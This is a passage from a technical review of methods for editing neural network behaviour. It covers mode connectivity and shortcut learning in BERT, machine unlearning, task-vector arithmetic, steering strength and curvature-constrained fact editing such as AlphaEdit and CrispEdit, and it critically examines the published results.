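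A developer who finds no barrier should therefore check whether the behaviour has changed on inputs unlike those used for the edit. In Lubana and colleagues' experiments, the failure of ordinary fine-tuning was visible in tests on the counterfactual images but not in accuracy on clean images.

### Language models that score alike

The networks with boxes were built to differ, but differences can also arise by chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found such differences in BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

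Some of the copies relied on a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the two sentences shared the same words. This gives the right answer for "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat was scared by the dog", but the wrong one if the second sentence is "The cat scared the dog". The diagnostic test HANS contains pairs on which the shortcut fails.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues measured the loss along the straight lines between these models. They found the largest barrier on any part of each line, which they call the convexity gap, and grouped models with small gaps between them. This gave two groups, and the 12 models in the smaller one relied more on the shortcut. The groups' average scores on MNLI were almost the same, at 84.4% and 83.9%, but on the shared-word pairs in HANS they were 30.1% and 9.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the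 better group often took the shortcut.

The difference seems to arise late in the calculation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared the internal representations of the two kinds of model and found that they differed mainly in BERT's later layers.

These results fit the conjecture that barriers separate different mechanisms, but they count against the converse. Within the larger group, the standard deviation was 11 percentage points on HANS but only 0.2 on MNLI, so models without large barriers between them could still generalise very differently. On the straight line between two models that relied on the shortcut, the HANS loss was substantially lower partway along than at either end, although accuracy did not always improve. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the groups on which the HANS loss rose to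 a peak while the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, so a developer measuring only MNLI would not have noticed the rise.

Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller group also did slightly worse on MNLI, so part of the difference between the groups could be in overall quality. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, ordinary test scores tracked the barriers better than the diagnostic scores did.

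They also experimented with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies did better on HANS and had barriers of similar size between them, but they formed no clear groups. The conjecture could still hold if the copies differ in some mechanism that HANS does not test. But one can always suppose such a difference, because the possible interventions are endless, and this makes the conjecture hard to refute.

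### Unlearning inside one basin

Unlearning is a behaviour edit that makes a model forget part of its training data, the *forget set*, while keeping what it learned from the rest, the *retain set*. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) looked for paths between unlearned models along which knowledge of the retain set stays high and knowledge of the forget set stays low. They tested language models on TOFU (facts about invented authors), MUSE (books and news) and the cyber-security part of WMDP (hazardous knowledge), as well as classifiers of images and medical text.

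Smooth paths were common. The table gives the largest barrier in the forgetting scores, which Cheng and Amiri measure from the worse of the two endpoints, for three sizes of language model:

| Share of data to forget | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Cheng and Amiri report that unlearning worked worse where the paths became smoother, so smoother paths in large models don't necessarily mean that unlearning succeeded. The path between two models can be perfectly flat even if both have failed to forget.

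Models along a smooth path could also differ greatly on measures that the path did not control. With the unlearning method RMU on MUSE's news articles, the scores for memorised text, forgotten knowledge and retained knowledge hardly changed along the path. But a privacy score, which indicates whether an attacker could tell that the model had trained on the articles, swung between +100 and −100, where zero is best. For a classifier of drug interactions, accuracy on the forget set, which reflects the behaviour being edited, was stable along the path, while accuracy on the retain set and on new test data, which reflects the capabilities to be kept, varied substantially.

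Cheng and Amiri also followed the straight line from the original model to the unlearned one. Along much of the line the model behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only near particular points. On MUSE, models stopped reciting the text before they lost the knowledge in it. This limits the use of partial edits. If the line has no barrier, applying half the edit causes at most half the increase in capability loss, but it may achieve far less than half of the forgetting. A partial edit may also stop a model from quoting a dangerous text while leaving it able to answer questions about its contents.

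An edit can follow a curve through parameter space instead of a straight line. In *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, Shi and Wang (2026) take an image classifier and a version of it produced by an existing unlearning method, and train a curve between them to keep the loss low on the retain set and high on the forget set. Models along the curve offer different compromises between forgetting and accuracy, and Shi and Wang still have to measure both to choose the best one.

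The ideal result of unlearning is a model retrained without the forget set, so Cheng and Amiri also examined the straight lines between retrained and unlearned models on TOFU. For most methods, the forgetting scores did not change smoothly along these lines, even when general performance was similar. Only NPO, which trains a model to avoid its old answers about the forget set, was smoothly connected to retraining. They infer that only NPO works like retraining. The claim about the other methods follows from Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, provided that no symmetry would remove the barriers between the models. The claim about NPO needs the converse, which Cheng and Amiri cite as an established finding. The conjecture does not imply its converse, so a smooth line to the retrained model is weak evidence that NPO removes the knowledge in the same way as retraining.

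## Editing a model by adding or interpolating weight differences

A developer can also edit a model by moving its weights along the straight line through the original and fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning has damaged other abilities, the developer can move the weights part of the way back towards the original without further training. Moving them past the original sometimes removes the behaviour that the fine-tuning taught.

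### Three operations

Write θ₀ for the original weights and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning on some task. The *task vector* is the difference between them:

τ = θ_ft − θ₀.

An editor can use task vectors in three ways:

- *Interpolation* applies a fraction α of the change, between 0 and 1: θ₀ + ατ.
- *Addition* combines changes from separate fine-tuning runs: θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …).
- *Negation* subtracts a change in order to remove a behaviour: θ₀ − λτ.

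A rough calculation shows why interpolation can be a good bargain. Suppose that, along the line, the capability loss is a parabola with its minimum at the original model, and the loss on the new task is a parabola with its minimum at the fine-tuned model. If full fine-tuning raises the capability loss by C and lowers the new-task loss by G, then a fraction α of the edit raises the capability loss by Cα² and lowers the new-task loss by

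G[1 − (1 − α)²].

At α = 0.5, the model gets three quarters of the benefit and a quarter of the damage. But the calculation does not bound C, which could be large and will differ between abilities.

A parabola is symmetric about its minimum, so subtracting half the task vector would also raise the capability loss by a quarter of C. A real loss may not be symmetric. Linear mode connectivity doesn't limit the increase, because it only covers the segment between the two models, and subtracting the vector moves the weights outside that segment.

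### The first experiments

The early experiments used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text and can therefore sort pictures into any categories a user describes. Fine-tuning its last layer on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 76.2% to 85.4%. But its average accuracy on five related test sets, which include sketches, sculptures and objects in varied scenes, fell from 73.3% to 71.8%.

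Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned the whole network and then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Compared with earlier methods, this raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on ImageNet and by 4 to 6 points on five related test sets. On six more datasets where the kind of picture also shifted, averaging raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model and lowered accuracy on the data used for fine-tuning by at most 0.3 points.

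If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. This is not true for a whole network. Wortsman and colleagues observed that accuracy stays high along the line between the two sets of weights, but they describe the exact shape of the landscape, and how errors on ImageNet relate to errors on other images, as open problems. They also found that small changes to the fine-tuning settings could make a large difference on the related test sets, and that they could not identify the best settings from ImageNet accuracy alone. The midpoint is not always a good choice either. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports no such benefit from it for CLIP models fine-tuned on partly masked images, perhaps because their weights had left the basin they normally share with the original.

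In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) used interpolation to improve CLIP on nine tasks it did poorly, such as recognising traffic signs. They fine-tuned a copy of CLIP on each task, then chose the α with the best average accuracy on held-out examples of that task and of ImageNet, their proxy for the abilities they wanted to preserve. Accuracy on the new tasks rose by 15 to 60 percentage points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point.

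ImageNet accuracy held up partly because the researchers measured it and used it to choose α. When they used four other tasks instead, the best α hardly changed, which suggests that an editor may not have to measure every ability. But all five tasks involve classifying ordinary photographs, so this isn't evidence about very different abilities. Patching also worked better in larger models, whose weights changed proportionally less during fine-tuning.

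Edits can also affect more than their target. Ilharco and colleagues split a set of satellite images into two halves with different categories and patched CLIP on one half, which raised accuracy on the other half by 7.3 points. They welcomed the gain, but it would be a side effect for someone trying to change only one behaviour.

Many of the same researchers introduced adding and negating task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). To make GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic, they fine-tuned a copy on toxic text and subtracted its task vector from the original. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, their measure of fluency, rose from 16.4 to 16.9, equivalent to an increase of about 0.03 in the average loss. That increase is small, but in the earlier example a capability collapsed while the average loss rose by only 0.02.

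They also used negation to make CLIP forget image tasks. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) repeated this experiment with eight tasks. In the largest model, subtracting a task vector cut average accuracy on the target task from 64.4% to 18.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.5%. The value of λ was chosen to reduce target accuracy as far as possible while keeping at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy, so the small ImageNet loss is a condition of the experiment rather than a finding about negation. The experiment measures how much forgetting negation can achieve within that limit, and later work such as *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) still evaluates negation this way.

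### When edits do not interfere

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* reported that the task vectors for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, which may explain these successes. Song and Zheng likewise say that addition relies on different tasks occupying roughly perpendicular sets of directions. But perpendicular edits can still interfere. By the quadratic formula, if the slope is zero, applying two edits together raises the loss by the sum of their separate effects plus τ₁ᵀHτ₂, which can be large even if the vectors are perpendicular. For example, with the loss ½(x + y)², a step of length 1 along either x or y raises the loss from 0 to 0.5, but taking both steps raises it to 2.

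Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore define the condition by the model's outputs. Suppose each task t has its own set of inputs, and these sets do not overlap. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x of a model with weights θ. The model has *weight disentanglement* if, for every choice of coefficients in some range,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t) when x belongs to task t,

and the output is still f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks. Each task vector then affects only its own task's inputs, and subtracting one leaves every other ability exactly as it was.

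Weight disentanglement would be a useful guarantee, but assuming it means assuming the conclusion, because it is equivalent to task arithmetic working as intended, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out. A developer can't tell from the loss landscape whether a model has this property and has to compare outputs before and after the edit. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested pairs of tasks by counting how often predictions on each task's inputs changed when they added the other task's vector as well. Few predictions changed near the original weights, but many did once the coefficients exceeded 1. The test uses only the two tasks' inputs, so it can't detect changes on other inputs.

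The requirement that inputs don't overlap is also a problem for behaviour edits. Photographs of cars are easy to separate from satellite images, but lying can occur on almost any question, including those that test a model's arithmetic.

### Why linearity is not enough

Some researchers, including Wortsman and colleagues, had suggested that weight arithmetic works because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the outputs respond linearly:

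f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀).

Here ∇f contains the rate at which the output changes with each weight. In a model for which this formula is exact, the effects of two task vectors on any output add up, but each vector can still change outputs on the other task's inputs. For example, suppose a model with one weight w outputs wx, task A uses the input 1, and task B uses the input 2. Raising w by 1 changes the answer for A by 1 and the answer for B by 2. Every edit that changes A's answer also changes B's, even though the model is linear in its weight. To leave B unchanged, A's task vector would have to satisfy τ_A·∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x in task B.

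Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues showed the same failure in real networks. They took image models with random starting weights, replaced them with their linear approximations, and fine-tuned the approximations on the eight tasks. The smallest model averaged 27.8% accuracy on single tasks. Adding all eight task vectors gave an average of 3.8%, below the 5.3% it scored before any training.

Linearity isn't necessary either. For the smallest pretrained CLIP model, adding the eight task vectors gave an average accuracy of 71.4%. Adding the same vectors to the model's linear approximation gave only 57.1%, so the non-linear part of the response improved accuracy.

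But linearity helps once pretraining has separated the tasks. Fine-tuning the linear approximation itself raised accuracy after addition to 76.5%. After negation, target accuracy fell to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, while ImageNet accuracy was almost the same. The advantage was smaller in larger models.

For linear models, they also prove a condition that is sufficient. The product

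k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the output on x. In the one-weight example, k(1, 2) is 2. One can split k into patterns over the inputs, called *eigenfunctions*. If each task needs only patterns that are zero outside its own inputs, the edits don't interfere. In CLIP, the patterns used for a satellite-image task were much stronger on satellite images than on photographs of cars. This helps to explain why the edits mostly worked, but the patterns would have to vanish on the cars to guarantee it.

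### Proving when subtraction works

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, analyse negation without assuming linearity, but for a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task has two possible answers and a characteristic pattern μ. Each input is a list of tokens, and the right answer depends on whether μ or its opposite, −μ, appears more often in the list.

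The relation between two tasks is the product of their patterns, ρ = μ₁·μ₂, which lies between −1 and 1. The tasks are irrelevant to each other if ρ is zero, aligned if it is positive and contradictory if it is negative. Li and colleagues then ask which values of λ in

θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂

keep the loss low on task 1 and high on task 2. For irrelevant tasks, any λ of zero or below works, although the limit they prove for the loss on task 1 grows with the size of λ. For contradictory tasks, a range of negative values works. For aligned tasks, the theorem offers no negative value at all. It allows only small values of zero or above, and only if the tasks are not too strongly aligned.

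They tested this on Colored-MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits, where the model had to tell odd digits from even ones. In task 1, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. The table shows three versions of task 2, each with the λ that gave the largest gap between task 1 and task 2 accuracy.

| Relation between tasks | Odd digits that are red in task 2 | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 (to keep) | Accuracy on task 2 (to remove) |
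|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 50% | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | 90% | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 5% | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

The editor can reduce performance on task 2 to chance while preserving performance on task 1 if the tasks are irrelevant to each other. For aligned tasks, the best choice is to subtract nothing, because none of the subtractions that Li and colleagues tried widened the gap between performance on the two tasks.

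The two successes are less impressive than they look. A model that ignored the digit's shape and answered "odd" whenever it saw red would score 95% on task 1, and 50%, 90% and 5% on the three versions of task 2. These are almost exactly the numbers in the table. The edited model also never learned task 2, since λ = 0 gives a model fine-tuned on task 1 alone. "Removing" task 2 may therefore be little more than not adding it. And a score of 5% on a question with two answers isn't forgetting, because reversing the model's answers would make 95% of them correct.

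Their experiment with a language model is closer to a real behaviour edit. They trained Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book. The model's score for reproducing the target book's text fell by 37%, but its scores for the other two books also fell, by 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*.

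### Behaviours that share a mechanism with a skill

Many harmful behaviours rely on skills that harmless tasks also need. Finding a security flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it, and a model that can write convincing dialogue for a liar can probably lie convincingly. If a harmful behaviour and a harmless task share a mechanism, subtracting the weight difference for the behaviour is likely to remove the skill the task needs.

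In a linear example, removing a harmful behaviour weakens a skill more when their patterns overlap more. Let the skill's strength be w·μ₁ and the behaviour's strength be w·μ₂, where w is the list of weights and the patterns μ₁ and μ₂ have length 1. Suppose both strengths are 1 and the overlap ρ = μ₁·μ₂ is 0.9. Subtracting μ₂ from the weights removes the behaviour completely but also cuts the skill from 1 to 0.1.

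An editor who knows μ₁ can do better by subtracting only the part of μ₂ that is perpendicular to it, scaled up until the behaviour is gone. This leaves the skill intact, but the edit must have length

1 / √(1 − ρ²),

which is about 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and about 7 for ρ = 0.99. If the loss on other abilities grows with the square of the length, as in the quadratic formula, these edits could do about 5 and 50 times as much damage elsewhere as an edit of length 1 with the same curvature. At ρ = 1 no edit can separate the two. The editor also has to know μ₁ accurately, and a real behaviour may overlap with many skills that nobody has identified.

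### Strength and side effects in language models

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to language models as an edit gets stronger. A layer of a network turns its input h into Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. They write an intervention of strength m as

(W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb).

This covers fine-tuning some of the weights, LoRA, and *steering vectors*, which are fixed lists of numbers that a developer adds to a model's activations while it runs. A steering vector changes only b.

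For each prompt, the researchers prepared two answers, one showing a trait such as power-seeking and one showing its opposite. *Preference* compares the probabilities that the model gives the two answers. *Utility* depends on the sum of these probabilities, so it is high when the model readily produces either answer. In a Gemma model with 9 billion weights and a Qwen model with 7 billion, preference at first changed roughly in proportion to m and then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and declined as the edit grew stronger in either direction. All three kinds of intervention followed this pattern.

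Weak edits therefore do little damage to capabilities, as the parabolas suggested, but they may not change the behaviour enough. Xu and colleagues think that strong interventions push the activations out of the region that the later layers learned to handle. A formula based on this idea fits their curves closely, but it has several adjustable constants, so the fit is only modest evidence for the explanation. Their utility score doesn't test abilities unrelated to the prompts, such as arithmetic. They acknowledge that they mostly studied traits such as sentiment and style, and left safety-critical content largely unexplored.

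The best direction for an edit can also change. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (*Recoverable but Not Stationary*, 2026) trained a transformer of about 500,000 weights on four tasks with digits, including copying and sorting. They continued training on one task until another deteriorated, then retrained briefly on all four. For each task, a handful of directions accounted for most of the gradient. The average overlap between different tasks' directions was only 0.11, where 1 means identical. Training on one task still cut accuracy on the worst-affected other task by 56 to 95 percentage points, so nearly perpendicular directions gave little protection.

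During 100 steps of retraining, the overlap between a task's current and initial directions fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17. The researchers found a similar pattern in small LoRA adapters on two versions of GPT-2. Directions measured before the ability deteriorated captured less than 2% of the weight change that later restored it, compared with about 15% for directions measured afterwards. Anyone who identifies a behaviour's directions and then trains the model further may need to find them again. The evidence is weaker for large models, because the researchers couldn't distinguish the small set of directions from sampling noise in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

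Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also give a reason to think an edit can improve one task without much harm to others. Suppose an editor tries N random weight changes and keeps the one that most improves a task. If the loss responds linearly, the expected improvement grows as √(2 ln N), while the expected movement along any perpendicular direction is zero. On a Qwen model with half a billion weights, combining the answers of the best candidates gained about 10 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, with little damage to other tasks. This worked only for very small changes, because larger ones made the loss worse in every direction.

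They then turned the best weight changes into steering vectors and tested 14 combinations of model and task. On a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, one vector raised the BoolQ score by 6.2 points and lowered scores on the other tasks by an average of 0.2 points. On OLMo, an open model with 7 billion weights, the BoolQ vector raised the score by 1.2 points and lowered the others by an average of 17 points. Another OLMo vector, for school science questions, raised the score on those questions by 2.3 points with no average loss on other tasks. Neither the choice of model nor the size of the gain reliably predicted side effects.

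## Keeping an edit to directions of low curvature

Before making an edit, a developer can restrict it to directions in which the capability loss barely curves. A small change to the weights in those directions should do little damage. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm that can write 3,000 new facts into a language model in about six minutes. Any guarantee from such an algorithm depends on a bound that takes only a few lines to derive.

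### How much the loss can rise

Follow the loss along the straight line from the original weights θ to the edited weights θ + Δ. At a fraction t of the way, its curvature along the line is ΔᵀH(θ + tΔ)Δ. Integrating twice gives the exact rise:

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) = g·Δ + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) ΔᵀH(θ + tΔ)Δ dt.

Two assumptions turn this into a bound. First, the edit uses only eigenvectors of H(θ) with eigenvalues of at most λ, so that ΔᵀH(θ)Δ is at most λ‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the edit. Second, moving the weights by a distance d changes the curvature in any direction by at most Md. The integrand is then at most (1 − t)(λ‖Δ‖² + Mt‖Δ‖³), and

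L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≤ g·Δ + ½λ‖Δ‖² + ⅙M‖Δ‖³.

For a large model, the developer knows ‖Δ‖ exactly and can compute g with one pass through the reference set, but can only estimate λ. If the estimated curvature could be too low by δ in some permitted direction, the bound must use λ + δ instead of λ. The developer doesn't know M and can't determine it from measurements at the starting point.

The better the projection works, the more the bound depends on M, which is unknown. The cubic term, which contains M, exceeds the quadratic one when the edit is longer than 3λ/M. With M = 1, that length is 300 if λ is 100, but 0.03 if λ is 0.01.

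The loss 50(x − y²)² shows how an edit along a direction of zero curvature can still raise the loss. At the origin, the slope is zero and the curvature is 100 along x and zero along y, so a projection would allow any movement along y. A step of 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by only 0.005, but a step of 1 raises it by 50, because the loss stays at zero only along the curve x = y², which bends away from the y-axis. An editor who keeps measuring the curvature can follow that curve, but one who measures it only at the start will continue straight along y and raise the loss.

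### From penalties to projections

These methods come from continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed *elastic weight consolidation*, which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L_new(θ) + (c/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)².

Here c sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ estimates the curvature of the old task's loss along weight i. The estimate comes from the Fisher matrix, which is built from the gradients of the model's log-probabilities. Storing one number per weight takes little memory but ignores interactions between weights. For example, the loss ½(x + y)² has curvature 1 along both x and y. If c is 1, the step (1, −1) incurs a penalty of 1 even though it leaves the loss unchanged, while the step (1, 1) incurs the same penalty and raises the loss by 2. A penalty also sets no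 firm limit, since a large enough gain on the new task will outweigh it.

Orthogonal gradient methods block harmful directions instead of penalising them. They store the gradients of the model's outputs on old examples and remove any component along these gradients from each new training step. Each stored gradient contains one number for every weight in the model, so these methods soon need a lot of memory. Adam-NSCL, a 2021 method that Ikram and colleagues describe as the closest to theirs, needs less storage. For each layer, it records which combinations of activations normally enter the layer, and allows only weight changes that barely alter the layer's output for those combinations.

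Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, used the same kind of projection to edit facts. They treat a weight matrix W in the middle of a transformer as a lookup table. The input k, called a key, encodes a subject and a relation, such as the venue of the latest Olympic Games, and the output Wk encodes the answer. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀ and require the change ΔW to satisfy

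ΔW K₀ = 0, so that (W + ΔW)K₀ = WK₀.

The method finds such a change by computing the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and using only those with an eigenvalue of zero, which span the matrix's null space.

If ΔW K₀ is exactly zero, the layer's outputs for these keys stay the same however long the edit is. The bound for this kind of edit has no cubic term because its derivation uses no approximation. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues also keep eigenvectors with eigenvalues up to 0.01. The squared changes in the layer's outputs, summed over all the reference keys, can then grow with the length of the edit, up to 0.01 times its squared length.

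After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight LLaMA 3, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original for 98.9% of the deliberately false facts in CounterFact. Its scores on six general language tests held steady up to 3,000 edits, while the scores of models edited by rival methods fell towards zero. But the score for leaving facts about related subjects unchanged dropped from 89.5% to 67.9%. The guarantee doesn't cover these facts unless their keys are in the sample, and their keys probably resemble those of the edited facts.

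Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main editing scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. On the same LLaMA model, the MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and the BoolQ score from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. Most of this damage came after about 5,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan suggest the null space may fill up.

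Some of their results don't fit that explanation. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, the success rate was 99.8% after 2,000 edits, 48% after 5,000 and 97.8% after 10,000. A null space that had filled up would stay full, so it wouldn't explain the recovery, which Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge may be an artefact of the evaluation. They also found that edited models produced incoherent text, but couldn't tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

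AlphaEdit failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the Gemma-2 failure to a normalisation step that rescales the edited layer's output. This could explain why the edits didn't add the new facts, but not why they would damage old ones, since normalising an unchanged output gives an unchanged result.

### CrispEdit step by step

Ikram and colleagues start from the capability loss instead of the activations. Their algorithm has four steps:

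1. Choose a reference set, usually 10,000 samples of Wikipedia text.
2. Estimate the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which is the average of JᵀH_outJ over the reference set. J holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight, and H_out is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs.
3. Choose an energy threshold γ between 0 and 1. Rank the eigenvectors of G by eigenvalue and forbid the top ones, up to the point where their eigenvalues make up a share γ of the total.
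4. Train on the new facts, removing every component along a forbidden eigenvector from the gradient at each step.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.9 excludes only the first direction and leaves a maximum curvature of 10, while 0.99 also excludes the second and leaves a maximum of 1. The threshold therefore sets the share of the total curvature that is excluded, but the λ in the bound depends on how the rest is distributed.

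G is far too large to store. For one of the LLaMA matrices that Ikram and colleagues edited, with 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, G would have about 3.4 quadrillion entries. They use the Kronecker-factored approximation K-FAC, which replaces G with two much smaller matrices, A for the layer's inputs and S for the gradients at its outputs. Together these have about 222 million entries. Each eigenvector of the approximation combines one eigenvector of A with one of S, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. To project a gradient, the algorithm rotates it into the coordinates defined by these combined eigenvectors, sets the entries with high eigenvalues to zero and rotates it back.

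K-FAC treats a layer's inputs and output gradients as statistically independent and ignores interactions between layers, which Granziol and Juarev found to be large. CrispEdit limits only the direction of an edit, whereas CurvDelta also limits its length. CrispEdit's optimisation problem includes a tolerance ε for the capability loss, but its algorithm never checks whether the finished edit stays within that tolerance.

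The training step leaves another gap. Ikram and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. If the rescaling comes after the projection, as the published algorithm implies, the final step can again point partly in forbidden directions.

### The constraint as a KL divergence

For G to describe the rise in loss, the slope at the starting point has to be zero, which is doubtful for a large model. Ikram and colleagues avoid this assumption by measuring preservation with a *Bregman divergence*, which is the change in a loss minus the change that its initial slope predicts. For outputs z₀ before the edit and z after it, the divergence is

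D = ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀)·(z − z₀).

Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token y. In terms of the raw scores z, it is ℓ(z) = −z_y + A(z), where A(z) = log Σ exp(z_j). The term −z_y is linear and cancels out of D. The gradient of A at z₀ is p₀, the original model's list of probabilities, which leaves

D = A(z) − A(z₀) − p₀·(z − z₀).

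Now take the KL divergence from the original probabilities p₀ to the edited probabilities p. Since log p_j = z_j − A(z), it is

Σ p₀ⱼ(log p₀ⱼ − log pⱼ) = A(z) − A(z₀) − p₀·(z − z₀),

which is the same expression. CrispEdit's constraint is therefore the KL divergence that CurvDelta uses, averaged over the reference set.

The constraint no longer depends on the correct token y. It keeps the edited model close to the original whether the original was right or wrong, so correcting an old mistake counts as damage.

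A small KL divergence also doesn't imply an equally small rise in capability loss. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the edit lowers the model's probability for the right one from 50% to 45%. The KL divergence is 0.005, but the loss on that question rises by 0.105, about 21 times as much. The difference is the slope term that the Bregman divergence subtracts. Over many questions, this term can average out if the original probabilities match how often each answer is right, but the constraint doesn't ensure it.

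### Why AlphaEdit's constraint is stricter

Ikram and colleagues prove that every edit to a layer that satisfies AlphaEdit's exact constraint also lies in the null space of G for that layer, if both use the same reference set. Let aᵢ be the layer's input on example i. If ΔW aᵢ = 0 for every example, the layer's outputs don't change, so the model's outputs don't change either, and JᵢΔ = 0. The curvature along the edit is the average of

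(JᵢΔ)ᵀHᵢ(JᵢΔ),

which is zero because every term is zero.

If later layers don't use part of a layer's output, an edit can change that part freely without affecting the loss. CrispEdit would allow such an edit, but AlphaEdit would forbid it. Ikram and colleagues expect CrispEdit to write new facts with less damage because of this extra freedom.

This freedom comes with a weaker guarantee, which the proof doesn't cover. AlphaEdit's exact constraint preserves the reference outputs however large the edit is, while an edit in the null space of G is harmless only to second order, as in the bending valley. The proof also applies only to exact null spaces. In practice, both methods use approximate null spaces with different cut-offs, and neither space has to contain the other.

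### Results on LLaMA and Qwen

Ikram and colleagues first compared projections on LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough for them to compute the Hessian. They trained it on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, trying to keep its accuracy on digits. Projecting with the true Hessian gave the best compromise between the two tasks, G and K-FAC came close, and the activation matrix used by Adam-NSCL did worse. They recomputed the projection here whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, but for language models they compute it once, before training on a batch of edits.

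The main experiments wrote 3,000 facts at a time into LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The facts came from ZsRE (questions and answers), CounterFact and WikiBigEdit (changes to an online database). The edited models wrote out their answers, and another language model judged them. The measure of capabilities was the average score on MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval (following instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The first number in each cell is the share of new facts that the model gave correctly, and the second is the change in that average score, in percentage points.

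| Model and facts | CrispEdit, all at once | CrispEdit, in sequence | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, ZsRE | 80.5%, −0.4 | 71.1%, −0.7 | 70.1%, −17.7 |
| LLaMA, CounterFact | 79.4%, −0.8 | 66.5%, −0.2 | 74.9%, −24.2 |
| LLaMA, WikiBigEdit | 77.0%, −0.1 | 66.7%, −1.3 | 72.9%, −8.4 |
| Qwen, ZsRE | 77.8%, −6.7 | 55.5%, −5.1 | 7.2%, −33.1 |
| Qwen, CounterFact | 63.3%, −3.9 | 64.6%, −4.8 | 22.6%, −33.3 |
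| Qwen, WikiBigEdit | 62.9%, −4.0 | 53.4%, −6.0 | 0.7%, −32.0 |

The paper reports an average capability loss below 1%, which holds for LLaMA but not for Qwen. After the ZsRE edits, Qwen's score for following instructions fell from 48.3% to 32.8%. Even on LLaMA, the average combines gains and losses. ARC-Challenge fell by three or four points in all three runs with simultaneous edits, while GSM8K rose by up to three. Each test used 200 examples, which gives a score like ARC's a standard error of about 3.5 points. These changes could therefore be noise, but a real loss of that size would also be hard to detect.

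The success rates in the table are for prompts that introduce the question with a short instruction to answer it. When the prompt was only the question, success on LLaMA with simultaneous edits fell to 57%, 38% and 28% on the three datasets. AlphaEdit reached 74% on WikiBigEdit with question-only prompts.

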